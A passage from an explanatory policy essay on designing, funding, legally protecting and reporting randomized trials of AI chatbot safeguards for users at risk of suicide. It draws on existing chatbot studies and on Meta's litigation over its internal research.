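Researchers can study attempts with fewer people by enrolling those at the highest risk. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that earlier attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. Researchers could ask participants about it when they join. If 5% of the participants would otherwise attempt suicide during the trial, detecting a reduction to 4.5% takes about 28,400 people per group, a tenth as many as before. The result would apply mainly to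 people with such a history, but they are also the ones who most need the safeguard to work.

### Finding the people who leave

Users who stop replying may be the ones who got better or the ones who got much worse. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 Character.AI users completed a survey, but only 439 of them (37.1%) completed a second one about a year later. A quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots, so a follow-up message inside the app would not have reached them.

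Shorter studies can keep more of their participants. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) enrolled 486 students at three American institutions, and after six weeks 74% of one group and 70% of the other were still answering. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 89% finished. People in a crisis will probably be harder to keep. On Koko, only 41% answered a follow-up within hours. At that rate, a company would have to enroll about 40,000 people to get 16,400 answers. Enrolling more people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

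Follow-up also has to check for harm, including harm that makes the company's numbers look better. If alerts to parents lead some teenagers to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, a company that counts only those who still disclose them could see a benefit and miss the harm.

To catch this, the company has to assign accounts to groups before anyone discloses anything, and then survey a random sample of users from both groups, regardless of what they typed. It could ask them whether they had suicidal thoughts that they decided not to mention, and whether they have started using another chatbot, which the company can't learn from its own data.

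The number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the increase in risk, is a handy way to report such results. A safeguard that leads an extra 2% of users to hide their distress has a number needed to harm of 50. Kirk and colleagues calculated that for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a formal one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They treat this as a warning sign of dependence, though it isn't a diagnosis. A company could use the same calculation to weigh the users a safeguard drives away against those it helps.

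The US government's evaluation of 988 is a useful model for follow-up. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2024) planned five linked studies over five years. In one, crisis counselors would ask people whether researchers may contact them later, and those who agree would answer surveys about suicidal thoughts, attempts and the care they received. In another, researchers would listen to recordings and judge whether the danger eased during the call. A third would compare national trends in suicide attempts and deaths before and after 988 launched.

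None of these studies is randomized. People who had a bad call may be less likely to agree to a survey, and the comparison of trends has the usual weakness of a before-and-after design. But a chatbot trial could copy the idea of asking for permission at the moment of contact. Its survey should be shorter, because the questionnaires listed in the plan add up to about 120 questions. One of them, a five-question scale of suicidal thoughts, might be enough. SAMHSA could also add the question "Did a chatbot suggest that you contact us?", which would begin to connect the helpline's records to the chatbots'.

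### Writing down the analysis first

A company that measures enough things will eventually find one that improved. If a safeguard does nothing and the company tests eight independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Researchers can deal with this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their main outcome and planned analysis before they see the results. Kuta and colleagues preregistered eight comparisons and set a stricter threshold for significance to account for that number.

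The plan should also keep people in the group they started in, whether or not they used the product (an intention-to-treat analysis). In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed every session, compared with 39% of the therapy chatbot group. An analysis of only those who finished would have compared the therapy chatbot's most determined users with a broader mix of ChatGPT users, so the main analysis included everyone. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, randomized 45 students and analyzed the 42 who finished. Leaving out three people is a minor problem here, because a trial with about 14 people per group can detect only a very large effect.

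The best-known trial by an AI company shows that an analysis can undo some of the benefit of randomizing. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or open). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, and that personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open ones did.

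These estimates adjust for how long each person used ChatGPT every day. But the assignment itself affected that time, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If a voice makes people more or less lonely partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of the effect. A comparison of the groups as assigned, without the adjustment, would have been easier to trust.

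The study's best-remembered finding is that heavy users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomize the amount of use. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but some people may have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the study can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the overall drop in loneliness might have come from the holidays or the season.

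Kirk and colleagues' trial avoids the first of these problems because the researchers randomized the feature they most wanted to study. They adjusted one model's internal workings to make five versions, from very formal to very friendly. After a month, the difference in emotional health between people who used the friendly versions and people who used the formal ones was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. This null result is much more informative than most in the field because it rules out all but a very small effect. This trial also had no randomized group without a chatbot. The researchers compared their participants with 1,506 people who had used a chatbot only once, but those people came from a separate study.

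Both trials are encouraging precedents. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the OpenAI–MIT team got approval from an ethics board, preregistered its questions and paid each participant $100. An AI company can evidently assign people at random to different versions of its product and measure how they feel a month later. But Fang and colleagues tested voices and topics, Kirk and colleagues tested friendliness, and the Therabot team tested a whole course of therapy. Hardly anyone has randomized a safeguard for people in crisis, apart from the trials of referral messages on Koko and the Dutch helpline's site, which weren't AI chatbots of today's kind.

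The company testing its new referral could write its plan on one page. It would invite adults whose messages suggest suicidal thoughts, enroll 40,000, and randomly show each one the banner or the questions. The main outcome would be a conversation about the crisis with a counselor, health professional, friend or relative within three days, and the company would analyze everyone in the group they were first assigned to. It would ask about distress in a short survey the next day. After a month, it would send another survey by email or text, to reach people who had left, and ask about suicide attempts, hiding suicidal thoughts and using other chatbots. An independent committee would check the results during the trial and stop it if one group was clearly coming to more harm, as happened in CAST. The company would also commit in advance to keeping the banner if the questions were no better.

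## Removing the obstacles to running and publishing tests

A company with enough users for that trial may still decide against it, and its lawyers will probably be the first to object. If the trial found that a safeguard did nothing, a grieving family could demand the result in a lawsuit and use it to show what the company knew, much as families already use classifier flags.

### What Meta's research cost it

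Social media companies have already faced this problem. In 2020, scientists at Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and blamed the "existing media narrative" for the results, although one employee insisted the results were valid. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said in a statement carried by MTV Lebanon that the company stopped the study because the study's method was flawed.

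Stone may be right, since people who quit Facebook know they have quit and may expect to feel better. But a company that doubts a method can run a better study.

The lawsuits have since become expensive. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's earlier $375 million (Gil, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Later that month, less than ten days into a trial brought by four states, Meta agreed to pay states and territories up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*,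 2026).

*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) gives a much larger total, but $25 billion of it comes from a separate privacy case. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications. The settlement came before a jury could weigh that evidence, so nobody can say how much of the $17.1 billion is due to the research.

The accusations in these cases give a chatbot company more reason to avoid hiding research than to avoid doing it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that Meta had restricted the findings of a large study of young Instagram users and failed to disclose them publicly (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). A company that publishes a bad result and fixes the product is much harder to accuse of deceiving people. Publishing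 doesn't remove the legal risk, though, because a plaintiff can prove negligence or a design defect without showing that anyone hid anything.

Some evidence suggests that Meta's lawyers preferred not to know what certain studies would find. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told senators that when he was a researcher at Meta, lawyers blocked entire studies because having the data would be "risky" for the company. In answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a second former researcher also alleged that lawyers had prohibited certain topics. Meta disputes that its lawyers could reject projects or edited results. It says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual-reality platforms since 2022.

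The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers recounted advice from the company's lawyers. The lawyers had told them to "remove," "block" or "limit" research on teenagers to reduce Meta's liability. Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta was using the advice to obscure its liability, so lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect the documents. Probable cause is a low standard of proof, and Williams did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

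Other judges have not settled the matter. Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that a federal judge in California let Meta keep certain research documents confidential. In July 2026, D.C.'s appeals court left Williams's ruling in place because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

Others besides Meta are wary of written findings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which urged the court to reverse the ruling, cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell."

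### Legal protection in exchange for publishing

A blanket shield against lawsuits would be a poor way to encourage trials because it would remove the legal reward for a good result along with the fear of a bad one. Suppose a trial costs $0.5 million and has a 40% chance of showing that a safeguard works. A good result cuts the company's expected legal bill by $5 million, and a bad one adds $20 million.

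| Rule | Good result (40%) | Bad result (60%) | Average effect after paying for the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs can use the study | Saves $5 million | Costs $20 million | Loses $10.5 million |
| Blanket shield | No effect | No effect | Loses $0.5 million |
| Protection only if the company publishes | Saves $5 million | Costs $2 million | Gains $0.3 million |

These figures are invented. A company may run trials because it cares about its users or wants a better product, but only the last rule gives it a financial reason to do so.

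A company would earn the protection by publicly registering its main outcome and analysis before enrolling anyone, publishing the results by a fixed date, whatever they were, and fixing any harm within a set time. Plaintiffs then couldn't use the study to prove that the company knew its safeguard was failing, but they could still get the chats, the logs and every other internal document. American hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which keeps certain safety analyses out of court but leaves the patient's medical record available.

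Plaintiffs' lawyers could object that this rule takes evidence away from injured people, and it does when the company would have run the study anyway. If the company would not have run the study without protection, those people lose nothing and later users gain. A privilege for all internal research would have kept Project Mercury secret, but this rule would not have, because it excludes unpublished studies.

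A company might also gain legal protection by running a trial too small to find anything. The law would therefore have to set a minimum trial size or require someone outside the company to approve the design.

### Randomizing people in distress

Technology companies routinely run randomized experiments on their users, usually without asking an ethics board. US rules on human research mainly cover federally funded studies and products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, so a company testing its own banner may not need approval. Facebook's experience suggests getting approval anyway. In 2014 it published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether their moods changed, and many people were angry that Facebook hadn't asked users first.

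Ethicists usually judge a trial by equipoise, which Benjamin Freedman defined in 1987 as honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. A trial comparing the banner with the questions easily meets this standard, because the Koko and Dutch trials had different results and both groups would get a crisis number. Withholding the number is harder to justify. The evidence for referrals is thin enough that someone could claim equipoise, but if referrals do save lives, people in the group without the number could die as a result.

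Some users will object even to the easier trial. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. But a company that shows everyone an untested banner is also trying something out on its users, without learning whether the banner works.

Consent is harder, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to be able to read a form. The company could ask users while they are calm, perhaps in the product's settings, though those who agree may differ from those who don't. If it invites people after a worrying message, as in the plan above, it should show the crisis number before the invitation. Under the federal rules, an ethics board can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and doesn't harm participants' rights. A test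 of two wordings might qualify. Asking a parent for permission could reveal suicidal thoughts that a teenager had told only to the chatbot, which is a good reason to start with adults.

Ethics boards may also worry that surveys about suicide will make people more suicidal. In a 2014 review of 13 studies, Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after researchers asked about them. Researchers who run these surveys still need a plan for reaching anyone whose answers suggest immediate danger.

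The board approves the trial before it starts. The separate committee that monitors the results then needs a stopping rule, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Five checks at the usual 5% level give about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference between two equally good safeguards. One common rule is to stop early only if z exceeds 3.29, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand checks. With two groups of equal size,

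z = (a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of suicide attempts in the two groups. If there have been 70 attempts in one group and 50 in the other, z is 1.8 and the trial continues. At 90 and 50, z is 3.4 and it stops. Continuing at 70 to 50 is uncomfortable, since the 20 extra attempts might be real. For this reason, a committee may set a lower threshold for harm than for benefit and accept that it will sometimes stop a harmless trial.

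### Matching users to death records

American researchers can learn which users have died by checking the National Death Index, a federal file of death records. But matching requires details such as a full name and date of birth, which many accounts lack.

The people doing the matching never need to see a conversation:

1. The company sends an independent research center each participant's name, date of birth and a code for the trial group.
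2. The center matches the list with the death records.
3. It returns the number of deaths in each group and deletes the names.

The company doesn't learn who died, and the health agency doesn't see anyone's chats. But a list of people in a suicide trial is itself sensitive, so the company should mix other users into it under a third code. The center could also obtain a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally prohibits researchers from giving identifiable data to a court without the participant's consent. The certificate would not cover chats in the company's own files, so a family could still demand those.

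Small totals can also identify people. If an app reports one death in a group of 50, a relative may be able to work out who it was. Adding a small random number to each total makes this much harder. In a trial with 1,500 deaths in one group and 1,350 in the other, an error of two or three deaths hardly matters, but on a small app it would obscure any difference between the groups. Missed matches make the result less precise, but they don't change the percentage reduction if the same share is missed in both groups. If the center misses 20% of deaths in each group, it will count 1,200 and 1,080, which is still a 10% reduction.

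Some users will dislike any sharing of their conversations, however careful. In 2022, the American helpline Crisis Text Line stopped giving anonymized conversations to a for-profit spinoff after a public outcry. A trial that shares no conversations should be easier to defend, but the company still has to tell people about it.

### Getting evidence out of the company

Outside researchers can test what a chatbot says, but only the company can run randomized tests on its users or see which users came back. The European Union has tried to make social media more transparent with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and lets approved researchers apply for data.

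Mandatory reports have revealed little about whether safeguards work. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared Meta's and TikTok's risk reports with internal documents from American lawsuits. The reports described screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls. According to the internal documents, often fewer than 2% of minors adopted such tools, and Meta had correctly forecast that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional break reminder. TikTok's leaders at first required that new screen-time tools cut use by no more than 5%. The documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, but selective release would not easily explain the low adoption figures.

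Audits can also fail to check whether a safeguard works. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that neither TikTok's assessment nor the audit of it considered whether the time limits worked. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) considers risk assessment reports unlikely to provide meaningful transparency in their current form. The EU has also accused Meta and TikTok of breaching their transparency duties (McNeil, *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*, 2025). A law is more likely to get useful numbers if it specifies which ones companies must publish, such as the share of users who have each safeguard switched on.

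Meta's settlement with the states goes further. An independent auditor will get raw data and internal documents and assess how well the safety features work, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn what the auditor finds. The states could still use a bad audit to challenge a reassuring advertisement, because the settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

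In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions without suing them, and it used this power in its 2025 inquiry into seven AI companies. The Commission can use the power to collect existing evidence, but it is a poor way to create new evidence.

To produce new evidence, companies could pay an independent body to run the trials. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, since 1980. But a chatbot company would still control the product. Michael Wagner, who observed a joint study of the 2020 election by Meta and outside academics, called that arrangement "independence by permission." A contract can help by giving the outside body the full data and the right to publish without the company's approval. A trial in several countries must also follow each country's rules,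 which Partnership on AI warns may conflict.

### Reporting deaths and injuries

US medical device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Drug companies have 15 days to report serious and unexpected reactions. A device report doesn't count as an admission of fault, which makes it easier to file. Adam's Law requires a chatbot company to preserve conversations it knows led to a child's death or serious self-harm, so requiring it to send a report to a regulator would be a modest addition.

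The number of reports would be nearly useless as a measure of safety. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died at that rate, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Reports are better for finding patterns. A regulator who read 20 might notice that the same safeguard had failed the same way each time, perhaps at more than one company.

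A duty that starts when a company learns of a death gives the company a reason to avoid finding out about one. Letting families and doctors report deaths directly to a regulator, as the FDA does for drugs and devices, would help.

### What the FDA covers

The FDA could require outcome trials of some chatbots, but its power depends on what a company intends its product to do. Software offered as a treatment for depression is generally a medical device, while a chatbot for general conversation or wellness usually isn't. A statement such as "this is not therapy" can therefore help keep a product outside the authority of the agency most likely to ask for evidence, even if it changes nothing for users.

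The FDA had not authorized any generative AI devices for mental health when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025. Earlier that year, Woebot Health had shut down its therapy chatbot, and its founder, Alison Darcy, partly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorization. Strict rules for therapy products may therefore push people toward general-purpose chatbots that nobody has tested as treatments. Regulating products by how people use them would cover these chatbots too, but it could bring almost every large chatbot under FDA regulation. Companies also update their models before a six-month trial can finish. The FDA already lets device makers get some future changes approved in advance, but this would work better for a new referral message than for a new model.

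### Documents to ask for

A later report in the *Measuring Risk* series from the Knight-Georgetown Institute concludes that social media companies have the technical ability to prove that their safeguards work but lack the motivation and openness to do so. Chatbot companies probably hold many of the same kinds of records as social media companies. A judge can order a company to hand them over, and a regulator often can too. A journalist can't force a company to release them but can ask for them and report a refusal.

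| Document | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The launch plan, with its measures of success and any limit on lost use | Whether the company would have weakened a safeguard that worked too well |
| Forecasts of how many people would use the safeguard | Whether the company expected it to reach anyone |
| The share of users who have it switched on, by age | How many people it can protect |
| The classifier's error rates and every change to its threshold | How many people at risk it misses, and whether the company chose to miss more |
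| Behavior tests of the finished product for each version, including long conversations | Whether an update made replies worse |
| Plans and results of all randomized tests, published or not | Whether the safeguard changed what happened to people |
| The log of serious flags, with who reviewed each one, when and why they did or didn't act | Whether anyone responded to a known danger |
| Studies that employees proposed and the company refused, with the reasons | Whether the company avoided finding out |
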